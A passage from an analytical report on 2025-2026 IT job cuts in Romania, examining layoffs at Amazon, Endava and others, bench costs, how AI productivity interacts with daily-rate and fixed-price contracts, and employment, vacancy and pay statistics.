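Amazon was the largest employer among the eight. On 16 July Romanian media, citing sources inside the company, reported that it was preparing to lay off more than 500 people in Iași. Amazon told Ziarul Financiar that it had not yet decided the number but had informed the employees who might be affected (Ernst, *Amazon to reportedly cut around 500 jobs at Romanian development centre*). The centre had about 3,400 staff in 2024, so 500 jobs would be roughly 15%. Its headcount had already fallen by about 800 from a peak of more than 4,200 in 2022.

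A second Amazon figure from the same year probably refers to a different layoff. In October 2025 Nicu Ștefănuță, a vice-president of the European Parliament, announced that Romania would apply for EU money to help 417 people whom Amazon had dismissed in the first half of the year. Mediafax's *Ștefănuță* places them in the north-east, the region of Iași. The layoff reported in mid-July came too late for that period, but an earlier closure fits better. In November 2024, Romania Insider's *Amazon considering closing down machine learning department in Romania* (2024) reported that around 400 people in a department called AGI Data Services could lose their jobs from January 2025. If the 417 dismissals came from that closure, Amazon's two cuts in 2025 may have exceeded 900 jobs.

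Many of these people did not write software. The July cuts affected a division that supported Amazon's worldwide retail business. The data department managed and checked the data that goes into AI models, so its employees worked in the AI industry but were not necessarily programmers. The local press counted both groups as IT workers because their employer is a technology company.

Other notices came from the car industry. Eftene names Continental and the car-electronics maker Preh among the companies under pressure, and reports that Hella, a supplier of car lighting and electronics, would close its research centre and cut 66 jobs. Ernst, in *Car parts producer Forvia closes its second unit in Romania*, puts the number of employees affected at 74, which Hella's parent group Forvia confirmed, and describes the departures as voluntary. Forvia blamed difficult conditions in the European car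 industry. It had already closed a technical centre in Oradea in December 2024.

### Causes and the movement of work

Company announcements are good evidence of who plans to cut jobs and roughly when. They usually give a maximum number, though Amazon and Playtika gave none. They are much weaker evidence of cause, because phrases such as Aumovio's "strategic reorientation" or Bitdefender's "modernization" could describe cuts caused by a loss of customers as well as cuts caused by a change of technology.

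It is also unclear from most of the announcements whether the work moved to another country. Eurofound classifies every case in the table as internal restructuring, but that classification does not establish whether work moved abroad. Oracle's first round of cuts also included India and the Philippines, where labour is generally cheaper than in Romania. This is weak evidence against Oracle simply moving Romanian jobs to cheaper countries, since it could have cut one team in India while giving a Romanian team's work to another team there.

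Bosch is the only employer in the table known to have addressed the question directly. Its Global Business Services division, a captive centre, plans to cut 510 of 1,800 jobs in Timișoara by the end of 2030, as part of 3,400 cuts worldwide. According to Eurofound's *Bosch Global Business Services, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2025), company officials said that most of the reduction would come from automating processes and that they would not move the jobs to other countries. Bosch offered compensation under its collective agreement and the chance to transfer to other parts of the group.

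The statement is unusually clear, but it covers accounting, administration and human resources staff, so it is little evidence about programmers. It is also a five-year forecast, and the company cited the weak economy and changes in the car industry alongside automation. Checking it would require the division's headcount in each country over several years. The same kind of data would help assess the cuts at Oracle and Aumovio, as would job advertisements showing whether those companies later hired for the same teams elsewhere.

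Announcements of cuts don't include the jobs that other employers create nearby. In Timișoara, where Aumovio planned to remove at least 236 jobs, Piaxo is opening a centre with the battery maker Clarios. Eurofound's *Piaxo, Business expansion in Romania* (2026) records 120 new posts there by the end of 2026, for engineers in software, hardware, testing and related fields. Some of the people leaving Aumovio have the right skills for these posts. If an engineer moved from Aumovio to Piaxo after a few weeks out of work, the Aumovio job would still count as a loss.

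## Cuts at an outsourcing firm

Endava is the best-documented example of how an outsourcing firm in Romania comes to cut jobs. Its shares trade in New York, so it must publish its revenue and headcount, and its managers answer analysts' questions every quarter. In November 2026 the press also published an account of its plans for Romania.

### The reported plan

Doru Șupeală, a Romanian commentator, published the account on 13 November. According to Negrea, who relayed it that evening, employees heard at an online meeting that about 600 people were on the bench, meaning they had no project. Many had been there for more than 12 months, and some for 18, because the company struggled to find work that suited their specialisms and experience. About 300 people, or 7.5% of Endava's Romanian staff, were to leave in the following weeks, though managers had not yet chosen all of them. The company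 aimed to reduce the bench from about 5% of staff to under 2%.

Managers had begun talking to employees one by one. Employees could agree to end their contracts, but if they refused, Endava would abolish their posts. *Endava ar putea pierde circa 300 de angajați din România* (Munteanu, 2026) reports that the standard offer for leaving by agreement was two months' salary, with more for long service or good results. Some of the people affected had joined through EndavaX, a programme for young recruits.

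Endava's offer of two salaries was less than the three that Oracle offered its newest employees. Endava could dismiss an employee who refused only if it showed a real and serious reason for abolishing the post and gave the statutory notice, which is worth about a month's pay. Any severance on top of that would depend on the law and on Endava's collective agreement in Romania. If that agreement provides more than one monthly salary, an employee could get more by refusing the offer.

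Endava had a reason to prefer agreements. If just five employees refused one and were dismissed, the whole cut could become a collective dismissal, which requires consultations and notices.

Both articles rely on Șupeală, so they count as one source. Munteanu's, which is labeled as produced using AI, adds terms but no independent confirmation. Endava does not appear to have commented publicly on the plan, and Munteanu notes that the company had not announced dates or cities.

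### Whose staff the percentages describe

If 300 people are 7.5% of Endava's Romanian staff, the company employs 4,000 people in the country, which is slightly high but close to its own figures. Endava's *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual report to the American stock market regulator, lists 3,289 delivery employees (people who work on client services) in Romania on 30 June 2025, including 1,082 in Cluj-Napoca and 909 in Bucharest.

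The Romanian total must also include finance, personnel and sales staff. Endava had about 610 such employees in all of Central Europe, judging by the difference between its total headcount and its delivery staff there. Even if all of them worked in Romania, the Romanian total would have been about 3,900. The 300 departures would therefore be between 7.7% and 9.1% of the Romanian staff in June 2025.

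The 5% figure is harder to reconcile with a Romanian workforce of 4,000. A bench of 600 would be 15% of that workforce, and 5% would be only 200 people, fewer than were due to leave.

The percentage does fit the whole group. Endava (2026) reported 11,225 employees worldwide on 31 March 2026, and 600 people would be 5.3% of that total. The most likely explanation is that Șupeală's account combined a figure for the group's bench with a figure for Romanian departures. In that case, the 600 are spread over several countries, and the 15% never applied to Romania. Alternatively, all 600 are Romanian and the group's bench is larger than 5%. Endava's quarterly results do not give the size of the bench, so its published figures do not show which explanation is correct.

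If the 600 are the group's whole bench, the departures in Romania would equal half of it, although the country has only about a third of Endava's delivery staff. The bench would still be above the target of less than 2%, because the other 300 people would make up 2.7% of the remaining workforce. To meet the target, Endava would have to find projects for at least 80 of them or make further cuts.

### The cost of an idle engineer

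A hypothetical firm with 100 engineers shows why a few percentage points matter so much. Each engineer costs €200 a day in pay and taxes, and the firm bills clients €300 for each day an engineer works. The firm pays €20,000 a day whether or not every engineer has a project.

At 95% utilisation the firm bills for 95 engineers and takes in €28,500 a day, which leaves €8,500. At 85% it takes in €25,500 and keeps €5,500. Revenue falls by about a tenth, but the money left over falls by more than a third. The firm still has to pay for offices, sales staff and managers from what is left. At about 67% utilisation, nothing is left.

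Suppose the firm then dismisses ten of its 15 idle engineers. Its payroll falls to €18,000, and it keeps €7,500 a day. The firm bills the same amount of work as before, but its utilisation rises to 94%, which looks like a recovery.

An engineer who sits idle for a year costs the firm about €50,000. Severance of two months' pay costs about as much as keeping the engineer idle for two more months, so the firm recovers the money in the third month.

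Firms keep a bench of unassigned staff because they need people who can start when a client signs. If this firm dismisses a specialist in payment systems in May and wins a payments contract in July, it must recruit a replacement, possibly at a higher salary, and the client may not wait. Keeping an engineer on the bench for a few weeks is therefore reasonable. After 12 or 18 months, a suitable project is much less likely to turn up, and the engineer's skills may be out of date.

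The invented cost is close to the actual cost in Romania. Implement Consulting Group puts the industry's 2024 average at €24 an hour, or €192 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, keeping 300 people on the bench would cost about €14.5 million a year, or £3.1 million a quarter. Endava's adjusted profit before tax, which leaves out one-off items and some other costs, was £3.2 million for the whole group in the first quarter of 2026. Young recruits cost less than the average, so the actual saving may be smaller, but it would still be large compared with Endava's profit.

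### How Endava's bench grew

Endava's revenue in January to March 2026 fell 8.4% from a year earlier to £178.5 million, or 6.4% at constant exchange rates. Headcount fell only 1.2%, so revenue per operational employee fell about 7%, or 5% at constant exchange rates.

Prices don't explain much of that drop. On a call with analysts on 21 May, finance chief Mark Thurston described rates per working day as "pretty stable" (*Q3 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). If so, the company was mainly billing fewer days per employee. Chief executive John Cotterell confirmed that utilisation was much lower.

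Thurston said the bench had grown because Endava was training staff in AI and in Dava.Flow, its method for developing software with AI agents. More than 1,000 engineers, over a tenth of direct staff, were using the method or learning it. Cotterell said the retraining was essential preparation for new work and a big part of the reason margins had fallen. MarketBeat's *Endava Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* records that the investment had already cost about three percentage points of profit margin in the last quarter of 2025.

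Training and idleness can overlap, since a firm has good reason to train engineers who have no project. But going by the dates in Șupeală's account, training doesn't fully explain the idleness. Anyone who had been idle for 12 months in November 2026 already had no project when Thurston described the larger bench as an investment. If the account is right, many of those people went another six months without being assigned to the work they were supposedly preparing for.

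The dates also limit how much the conflict in the Middle East can have contributed. Cotterell blamed it for stopping deals that were ready to sign, and it affected revenue from the first quarter of 2026. The longest-idle engineers had lost their projects before then, so the conflict didn't cause their idleness, though it may have prolonged it. Endava's revenue was already falling, by 5.9% year on year in the last quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat.

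Cotterell also said that demand was generally weak. Clients were examining technology spending more closely than at any time since the slowdown began, and Endava was more exposed than many competitors because much of its work was discretionary. A bank, for example, must keep its payment system running but can put off a new mobile app for a year. The annual report lists a related risk, that clients generally make no long-term commitments and may end a project early.

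The number of Endava employees in its Central European EU countries, of which Romania is the largest, fell by 18% between June 2023 and June 2025, from 5,693 to 4,658. Over the same period its Asia-Pacific workforce more than doubled, to 2,237, but 1,018 of the added employees came with GalaxE, a company that Endava bought in 2024. Apart from that purchase, the region gained fewer than 200 people, so most of the lost European jobs evidently did not move to cheaper countries there.

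### An accounting failure just before the cuts

Endava also had an urgent reason to save money that had nothing to do with AI. EconoTimes' *Endava Expects Fiscal 2026 Restatement After Missing Annual Report Deadline* (2026) describes an internal review of Endava's agreements with companies that were both customers and suppliers. Endava had recorded revenue from these agreements incorrectly, and the review found that some of them had no economic substance.

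The company warned investors not to rely on its results for the nine months to March 2026. It missed the 2 November deadline for its annual report and began discussing its credit facility with lenders. By its preliminary estimate, it had about £55 million in cash at the end of September. It had owed £195.8 million in March, and Thurston had told analysts that borrowing had risen mainly to pay for share buybacks.

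Top management also changed. Thurston went on administrative leave on 21 September and resigned in October. Rob Machin became interim chief executive on 2 November, eleven days before Șupeală published his account. A new chief executive in talks with lenders has good reason to cut costs quickly, and people who bring in no revenue are an obvious place to start. The timing suggests that the accounting trouble hastened the cuts, though that trouble can't explain why so many engineers were idle.

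The review also makes the revenue figures for 2025 and 2026 less reliable. Endava expects to adjust revenue by 2% to 4% of its total for the year to June 2025, and expects adjusted profit to fall. Revenue therefore probably fell by more than 8.4%, and most of the £3.2 million profit may disappear. The headcount figures should be sound, because the review concerned contracts. Endava's finances make it a poor guide to how many jobs other outsourcing firms in Romania will cut, even if they have the same clients and face the same technology.

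### What AI does under each kind of contract

Most of Endava's clients have daily-rate contracts, which the industry calls "time and materials", and pay for each day an engineer works. Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays an agreed sum for a finished piece of work, however long it takes. Endava also sells "outcome-based" contracts, which link its fee to a result, such as an improvement in a client's payment operations.

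Suppose a team of ten engineers at the invented firm starts using AI, and seven can now do the same work. Before the change, the team brought in €3,000 a day and cost €2,000. The team's profit after the change depends on the contract and on what the firm does with the other three engineers.

| Contract | Revenue a day | Left over if three sit on the bench | Left over if three leave or move to other paid work |
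|---|---|---|---|
| Ten engineers, before AI | €3,000 | – | €1,000 |
| Seven, paid by the day | €2,100 | €100 | €700 |
| Seven, fixed price | €3,000 | €1,000 | €1,600 |
| Seven, after the client negotiates 30% off | €2,100 | €100 | €700 |

(The last column leaves out any income from the other work.)

A firm that bills by the day loses 30% of its revenue by becoming more efficient. To avoid that, it would have to raise its daily rate by 43%, from €300 to about €429. Some clients might accept a higher rate for a faster team, but those that know AI did much of the work are likely to want the saving for themselves. Until the three spare engineers find another project, the firm keeps only €100 a day, down from €1,000.

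The fixed price protects revenue but not jobs. If the three stay on the bench, the firm earns what it earned before AI. It gains only when they move to other paid work or leave, so it has the same motive to cut its bench as a firm that bills by the day. It also carries more risk, because if the work turns out to need nine engineers, it pays for the extra two. When the contract comes up for renewal, the client can ask for a lower price or seek one from competitors.

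Endava's managers described much the same process in May. Cotterell said that more than 75% of staff used AI in their daily work and that clients were "harvesting a little bit more of that benefit than we would prefer". Thurston said of the higher productivity, "It sort of erodes revenues." These admissions are more persuasive than a general claim about AI in a layoff announcement, because they were bad news for the investors listening. They don't show how much revenue Endava lost this way.

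In response, the company is moving away from daily rates. Thurston estimated in *Q3 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* that daily rates had fallen from 77% of revenue in the year to June 2025 to about 71% in early 2026. (The transcript gives the first figure as "GBP 77 million", evidently an error.) He said profit margins on the new kind of work were significantly higher but gave no numbers.

The move to outcome-based contracts can itself leave more engineers without billable work, because a firm must keep paying those it has set aside for a project while the deal is delayed. Cotterell said large contracts of this kind, worth tens of millions of pounds, were taking five or six months to close, when Endava had expected three or four. Clients' lawyers were still learning how to write them, and he expected the process to speed up as clients gained experience.

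### Whether cheaper software creates enough new work

The main argument against expecting large job losses is that demand for software rises as it gets cheaper. An insurer that couldn't justify paying €1 million to replace its claims system may be willing to pay €700,000. A client may also keep all ten engineers and ask for more features, so none of them is left without a project.

If seven people can do the work of ten, clients must order 43% more work to keep all ten busy. If the firm passes on the whole saving, prices fall by 30% and clients can buy that much more work without spending more. If it keeps half the saving, prices fall by only 15% and clients would have to spend 21% more. Endava's effort to keep more of the benefit from AI may therefore help its profits but make it harder to keep its engineers employed.

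Work that Endava classes as "AI-driven" grew from 5% of its revenue in early 2025 to 15% a year later, or from about £10 million a quarter to £27 million. Over the same period, its other quarterly revenue fell by 18%, from about £185 million to £152 million. The growth in AI-driven work made up for about half of that decline.

The new AI-driven work probably replaced less than half of the lost jobs, because a contract with a higher margin usually pays for fewer working days per pound of revenue. Endava itself decides which projects to call AI-driven, and some of them may have replaced older projects for the same client. The weak economy also reduced traditional work, so the 18% does not measure AI's effect. The figures show only that new demand had not yet made up for the losses at Endava.

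Romanian executives have described smaller changes. *AI schimbă echipele din IT* (Grosereanu, 2026) reports the views of Adrian Florian, joint chief executive of Wolfpack Digital, a software developer with offices in Cluj-Napoca and Dublin. He rejects the idea that AI simply turns a team of ten into a team of three. He expects people to work more independently, understand more of the product and leave repetitive tasks to AI.

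Victor Motogna, the company's head of engineering, argues that AI can't take over responsibility for a product. Somebody still has to judge whether the code is safe and fits the rest of the system, so engineers write less by hand and spend more time checking and deciding. Grosereanu cites a Google Cloud survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in which almost a third had little or no trust in code written by AI. In the invented example, the project might need eight or nine people instead of seven because of the extra checking. Under a fixed price, the firm would then keep €1,400 or €1,200 a day instead of €1,600.

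Wolfpack has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells the work of its engineers, and the article draws on a company press release. But Florian's account is less reassuring about future jobs than about present ones, because he also says that a company no longer has to add a role automatically each time its workload grows. Grosereanu goes further and writes that smaller teams can carry out some projects. An outsourcing firm that follows this approach can take on more work without hiring, and can shrink by leaving posts empty when people resign, which would not show up in a count of layoffs.

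## What employment, hiring and pay figures show

Layoff announcements show only gross job losses, the total number of jobs employers cut in a period. The net change in employment is jobs created minus jobs lost, and it can be positive even in a year with many announced layoffs. If ten companies in Cluj cut 50 jobs each while 100 others hire six people each, gross losses are 500, but the city gains 100 jobs.

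### Gains and losses at 25,000 companies

In June 2026, ZF Corporate, the subscription edition of the business newspaper Ziarul Financiar, published *Ce arată analiza datelor pentru 25.000 de companii de IT*, an analysis of layoffs and hiring at some 25,000 IT companies in 2025. The headline gives 12,478 layoffs, 11,193 hires and net growth of 1,285 jobs. These figures can't all be right, because that many layoffs and hires would mean a net loss of 1,285 jobs.

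The two labels are probably reversed, meaning the companies added 12,478 posts and lost 11,193. The article's opening attributes all of the net job creation to large companies and reports that the 500 largest by turnover added a net 1,909 posts. This makes sense only if the industry grew overall, in which case the smaller companies lost a net 624. If the labels are correct and the word "growth" is wrong, the smaller companies lost a net 3,194. In both cases, the industry's net change was about 0.7% of the 195,929 people who worked for IT companies in 2024.

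"Layoffs" is probably the wrong word too. An analysis of so many companies most likely uses their annual accounts, which state the average number of employees. Comparing each company's average with the year before can give separate totals for increases and decreases, but it can't show whether people were dismissed, resigned or retired. The national employment agency's records also make 11,193 dismissals in IT hard to believe. Employers in all sectors completed only 8,251 collective dismissals in the first eight months of 2025, so most of the IT dismissals would have had to fall outside the collective procedure.

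If the figures are changes in headcount, they understate how many people changed jobs. A company that loses 30 employees and hires 25 counts as a loss of five. The number of people who left an IT employer in 2025 was therefore probably much higher than 11,193, and so was the number who joined one.

Annual averages also lag behind job cuts. Oracle planned to cut 404 people by the end of 2025, but they were on its payroll for most of that year, so their departure would barely lower the 2025 average. It would show up mainly in the 2026 accounts, which companies file in 2027.

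Despite these weaknesses, the analysis helps interpret the press count of 2,500 lost posts. IT companies lost more than four times as many posts in 2025, yet their total employment probably grew slightly that year. A loss of 2,500 posts therefore does not prove that the industry is shrinking.

But the net gain in 2025 was only 1,285, so a modest rise in losses could erase it. If the 2,500 cuts were in addition to losses as large as the previous year's, and hiring stayed the same, employment would fall by 1,215. If the cuts were only the visible part of a normal year's losses, employment could have kept growing.

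The national total also combines different local trends. According to the same headline, companies in Cluj were hiring while those in Timiș, the county around Timișoara, were cutting jobs. Aumovio and Bosch did not announce their Timișoara cuts until December 2025, so the decline there began before those cuts could have had much effect. A vacancy in Cluj is little help to an engineer laid off in Timișoara unless they can work remotely or are willing to move.

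### Whether IT employment fell in 2026

Official statistics could show whether total employment in IT services fell in 2026, but the evidence available for that year doesn't include a figure for it.

Romania's National Institute of Statistics (INS) counts employees by economic activity every month. Eurostat has a quarterly series for employment in information and communication, which the ECB (2025) also carries in its data portal. That category includes telecommunications, publishing and broadcasting as well as IT, so a drop in the series could come from job losses outside IT.

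Comparing 2026 with 2025 is also harder than usual. In 2026, INS began using a new version of the national classification of economic activities for its wage statistics, according to its *Câştigul salarial mediu brut pe economie în luna aprilie 2026* (2026). If INS also applies the new version to employment, some companies may move between categories. This would look like a job loss in one category and a gain in another, even though no one had changed jobs.

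The evidence up to 2025 suggests that IT employment levelled off, though sources disagree about when it peaked and whether the small changes since then were rises or falls. Outsourcing Today's *How Romania's growth shift and AI are reshaping the job market* reports an analysis by Valentin Tătaru and Ștefan Posea, economists at ING Bank Romania, who found that IT employment reached a record in late 2023 and then declined slowly while turnover kept rising. ANIS puts the peak in 2022 and found a small increase in 2024, and Ziarul Financiar's figures imply another in 2025. The sources may define the industry differently or compare different months.

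IT workers who lost their jobs had less chance than before of finding work in other sectors. Tătaru and Posea put total employment at 5.12 million in December 2025, down from a record 5.18 million in March. The central bank, BNR, found that the number of employees in November was 0.5% lower than a year earlier.

The state's register of employment contracts shows a steeper fall. *Câți angajați sunt oficial în România* (Marin, 2026) reports 6,477,997 active contracts at the end of 2025, 249,374 (3.7%) fewer than a year before. One person can hold two contracts, so the drop probably overstates how many people were left without work.

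The EU's count of ICT specialists would better show whether technical work is disappearing. It comes from the Labour Force Survey (EU Reporter, 2025), which is based on interviews with households, so an engineer who leaves an outsourcing firm for a bank is still counted. The count also includes self-employed contractors, whom a company's payroll figures would miss.

The number of ICT specialists in the EU rose by 2.6% in 2025 to 10.45 million, according to The Brussels Times' *ICT workforce hits 10 million in EU, growth slows sharply in 2025*. It had risen by 4.5% the year before. In Romania, ICT specialists' share of employment fell slightly in 2025, so the country missed out on the growth elsewhere in the EU.

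In October 2026 Corina Vasile, executive director of ANIS, predicted that the Romanian industry would keep growing, though probably more slowly without favourable public policies. She also expected more layoffs, with some jobs disappearing and others replacing them, according to Capital's *Piața muncii are nevoie de tineri*. An industry's sales can grow while its workforce shrinks, as Tătaru and Posea had already seen in Romanian IT, so a small fall in employment in 2026 is plausible but unproven.

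### 2,500 jobs as a share of the workforce

The press count comes to roughly 1% of the workforce under any of the usual definitions.

| Workforce | People | 2,500 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of IT companies, 2024 | 195,929 | 1.3% |
| ICT specialists at any employer, 2024 | 222,000 | 1.1% |
| "IT specialists", ANIS estimate, June 2026 | about 250,000 | 1.0% |

The last row has the weakest basis. Edward Crețescu, the president of ANIS, had earlier put the industry at "approximately 200-250,000" people, according to stiripesurse.ro's *Industria IT, la un punct de cotitură după eliminarea facilităţilor fiscale*. The 250,000 that his vice-president gave in 2026 is the top of that range, so using it makes the layoffs look slightly smaller.

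Errors in the press count affect the calculated share more than the choice of workforce does, but they don't change its order of magnitude. Even with Aumovio's maximum and the Endava departures added, the total would be 3,800, or 1.7% of all ICT specialists.

A halt in growth can reduce IT employment, relative to its earlier trend, by more than the layoffs did. Nistor (2025), the chief economist of Banca Transilvania, calculated that Romania's ICT workforce had grown by more than 58% in a decade. With 222,000 specialists in 2024, that is an average of about 8,000 additional jobs a year. If growth stops, Romania will have about 8,000 fewer technical jobs after a year than on the old trend, even without dismissals. That shortfall is more than three times the press count of layoffs.

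### Fewer openings

Most figures on hiring in 2026 cover the whole economy. INS counted 28,300 vacant posts in the first quarter, 4,300 (13%) fewer than a year earlier (Draghici, 2026, *The number of vacant jobs, in the first quarter of the year*). The year-on-year decline had been steeper in the last quarter of 2025, when vacancies fell by 5,900 (17%) to 28,400 (Ionescu, 2026, *Number of job vacancies down by 3,300 in Q4 2025 against Q3*). Vacancies were therefore low but had nearly stopped falling by early 2026.

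Employers advertised nearly 50,000 jobs on eJobs, a large Romanian recruitment site, between January and mid-March 2026. That was about 10% fewer than in the same period of 2025, according to Lupășteanu (2026), in *Number of jobs posted by Romanian employees down by almost 10%*. Insurance companies doubled their postings from 2,300 to 4,600. Excluding insurance, postings fell by about 15%.

The eJobs number is higher than the official one because the site adds up every advertisement placed over several weeks, while INS estimates how many posts are vacant at a given time. Neither number measures hiring directly, since an employer can advertise a post and never fill it, or fill ten posts with one advertisement. The eJobs number also leaves out recruitment through LinkedIn or employees' contacts, which many software companies use.

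Evidence on job openings in IT itself is more limited. The most direct report, the July 2026 Romania Insider article *IT tops sectors in Romania with highest salaries despite layoffs*, said that hiring volumes fell in the first half of the year. Its title also refers to layoffs, so employers were apparently cutting jobs and hiring less at the same time.

ANIS surveyed its member companies in August and September 2025, and 62% named changes in tax law as the main negative influence on team size that year, according to Outsourcing Today's *ANIS Sentiment Survey 2025*. ANIS was also asking the government for stable taxes, so its members had a reason to stress this answer. The survey is therefore better evidence that companies were holding back on staff than of their reasons for doing so.

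The number of applications is a poor measure of competition for technical jobs, because one person can send dozens in an evening. Dumitrescu reports in *Romania's map of salaries shows Bucharest, western counties on top* that eJobs recorded more than 130,000 jobs and 5.1 million applications in the first half of 2025, or about 39 applications per job.

The classified-advertising site OLX also reported more candidates and fewer openings in early 2026. According to businessforum.ro's *OLX* (2026), hospitality jobs received 327,822 applications, shop and cashier jobs 312,327, and sales jobs 215,929. Programmers would not seek most of these jobs, so the OLX data shows a harder market for workers in general but is weak evidence about IT.

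Job sites also have an interest in the market they describe, because they sell advertisements and services to employers and need candidates to keep visiting. BestJobs, another recruitment site, advised candidates in its review of the year, *Salary Growth in 2025* (2025), to invest in specialisation, and told companies that attracting and keeping the right people would be hard. Both messages encourage people to use a recruitment site. Its observation that there were fewer open roles is more credible, because fewer openings are bad for its business and the official vacancy count also fell.

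### Why pay stayed high

IT was still the best-paid field on the Romanian market in the first half of 2026, according to the July article in Romania Insider. The ranking varies by source and method, and in official statistics IT and oil and gas extraction have each ranked first at different times.

INS and eJobs report very different pay levels for IT. INS divides what employers pay out, including bonuses, by their average number of employees, while eJobs uses Salario, its salary comparison tool. Agerpres' *INS* (2026) gives the INS figures for February 2026, and Lupășteanu's *Statistics* (2025) gives those for September 2025. Dumitrescu's *Romanian IT, energy sectors see largest salary increases in 2025* and Romania Insider's *IT continues to lead ranking of sectors with the highest salaries* (2026) give the eJobs figures.

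| Who measured | Period | Average net monthly pay in IT | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| eJobs (Salario) | 2025 | 8,000 lei | Dumitrescu |
| INS | September 2025 | 12,136 lei | Lupășteanu |
| eJobs | early 2026 | 8,000 lei | Romania Insider |
| INS | February 2026 | 12,952 lei | Agerpres |
| INS | April 2026 | 14,249 lei | INS |

The INS average for February is about 60% above the eJobs figure. Bonuses and a minority of very high salaries raise the INS average, while people who use a job site may be younger or worse paid than their colleagues. The INS figures are better for comparing industries because they are based on what employers actually paid, but they are a poor guide to trends over a few months. Pay in programming and IT consultancy fell by between 7.5% and 9.5% from March to April 2026, and INS attributes such drops mainly to bonuses paid in March.

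Accounts of pay rises also conflict. Barză described frozen salaries in the industry in July 2026, but eJobs reported an increase of about 11% for IT in 2025, and BestJobs reported 14% for IT candidates (Rosu, 2025). Timing may explain the difference, since the average salary on eJobs was 8,000 lei in both 2025 and early 2026, which fits a rise followed by a freeze.

A change in the mix of junior and senior staff could also explain some of the 2025 increase in average pay. Suppose a team has seven experienced engineers earning 15,000 lei a month and three juniors earning 6,000. Their average pay is 12,300 lei. If two juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to 13,875 lei, about 13% more, though nobody has received a raise. Average pay across an industry can therefore rise when companies stop hiring beginners, even if no individual salary changes. The published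 averages don't show how much of the 2025 increase came from this effect.

Across the economy, average net pay rose by 3.5% in the year to April 2026, but its purchasing power fell by 6.5%, according to INS. These figures imply that prices rose by almost 11%, so a programmer whose net salary had not changed since April 2025 could buy nearly a tenth less with it.

### How a hiring freeze removes jobs

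A company can shrink without dismissing anyone. If a company with 1,000 employees loses a tenth of its staff to resignation and retirement each year and doesn't replace them, it has 900 left after one year, 810 after two and 729 after three. More than a quarter of the jobs have gone, but the company has paid no severance and sent no notice to the labour inspectorate, and a layoff tracker would not count any of these losses.

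The same arithmetic applies to the whole industry. If, to take a hypothetical rate, a tenth of the 195,929 employees of IT companies left their employers in a year, about 19,600 posts would become vacant. Leaving one in eight of them empty would remove nearly 2,500 jobs, as many as in the press count. Even a low departure rate would create enough vacancies for a reduction of this size. Tătaru and Posea found that hiring in Romania had largely shifted from adding staff to replacing people who leave, so employers could shrink by leaving some of those posts empty.

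Employers have good reasons to prefer resignations to dismissals. They pay no severance, avoid the consultation that a collective dismissal requires, and don't alarm clients or the remaining staff. But they don't choose who leaves. The best engineers often find new jobs most easily, so a firm that relies on resignations may lose the people it most wants to keep.

### Juniors and graduates

A hiring freeze mainly hurts people who don't yet have a job. If the company with 1,000 employees had replaced its leavers with graduates, it would have offered 100 first jobs a year instead of none. The graduates it would have hired receive no severance and don't appear in company announcements.

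Romanian outsourcing firms had particular reason to hire juniors while business was growing, because they could put beginners on a client's project beside experienced colleagues and bill for the beginners' time as they learned. Tătaru and Posea attribute the industry's expansion partly to large-scale recruitment of junior staff. A firm with experienced engineers between projects will try to place them first, since it already pays them. Endava's reported plan also covered some of its EndavaX recruits, so young people already hired were at risk too.

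Several sources agree that openings for juniors have become scarce. Barză reported this in July 2026. In October, Capital described a collapse in junior hiring, and ANIS proposed that the state help pay for young recruits through vouchers. ANIS represents the companies that would receive this money, so it has an interest in making the problem sound severe. Tătaru and Posea, who have less to gain, expected entry-level IT recruitment to weaken further. But without a count of junior posts filled each year, the size of the fall is unknown.

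Vouchers could help if the cost of training is what keeps firms from hiring juniors. A junior may need months of supervision before a client will pay the full rate, and the vouchers could cover part of that time. They would help less if the firm had no project for the junior. Some of the money would also go to companies for people they would have hired anyway.

General figures on youth unemployment are a poor substitute for data on IT graduates. The unemployment rate for young people in Romania was 28.2% in February 2026, compared with 6% for the whole workforce (Lupășteanu, 2026, *Romania posted a 6% unemployment rate in February*). The youth rate covers only young people who are working or looking for work, so it leaves out most students. Many of those it covers left school early, and their prospects differ greatly from those of a computer science graduate in Cluj.

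The damage from a freeze can build up over several years, even if the number of openings stays the same and no company lays anyone off. Suppose 1,000 graduates a year compete for 600 junior posts. In the first year, 60% find one. The other 400 try again the next year alongside 1,000 new graduates, and the success rate falls to 43%. In the third year, 1,800 people compete for the 600 posts, and only a third succeed.

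In practice, some graduates would stop waiting for IT jobs and emigrate, continue their studies or take other work. This would improve the odds for the rest, but those who left would be harder to bring back. Engineers who are experienced in 2031 will have to have started as beginners in the years before, so firms that skip several years of recruitment may later have to compete for a small group of people with the right experience.

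## How much of the loss AI explains

When a company links a layoff to AI, there are three possible explanations. AI may now do the work of the people who left (replacement). The company may have cut its payroll to free money for AI, whether or not AI can do their jobs (funding). Or managers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway (relabelling). Globes' *AI layoffs mount amid software sector bloodbath* separates replacement from funding, notes that one layoff can have several reasons, and also describes the case of a company whose own business AI threatens.

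| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The team already used AI, and fewer people now complete the same work | The company soon refills the posts or moves them to another country |
| Funding | Spending on AI rises as the payroll falls, and the cuts reach teams whose work AI can't do | The savings are tiny beside the spending |
| Relabelling | Sales had fallen, or managers had planned the cuts, before anyone mentioned AI | Sales are growing, and output holds up after the cuts |

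Announcements of job cuts in Romania rarely include any of this evidence. Most of what researchers know comes from the United States, either from the reasons employers give for cuts or from measurements of how AI affects programmers' output and jobs.

### What employers say

The best-known count of the reasons employers give for job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts its total for January to November 2026 at 692,510 announced cuts. Employers cited AI for 142,393 of them, or about 20%, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same data. Of those AI cuts, 20,992 were in November and 121,401 in the first ten months.

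The figures behind that average vary greatly. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives the figures to July, and the futures exchange company CME Group (2026) gives those for May.

| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts | Cuts for which employers cited AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| May alone | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
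| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

In October the share was below 3%, and November's AI count was more than 16 times October's. The share moves this much because a few large employers account for much of each month's cuts and because companies choose which reason to give for them.

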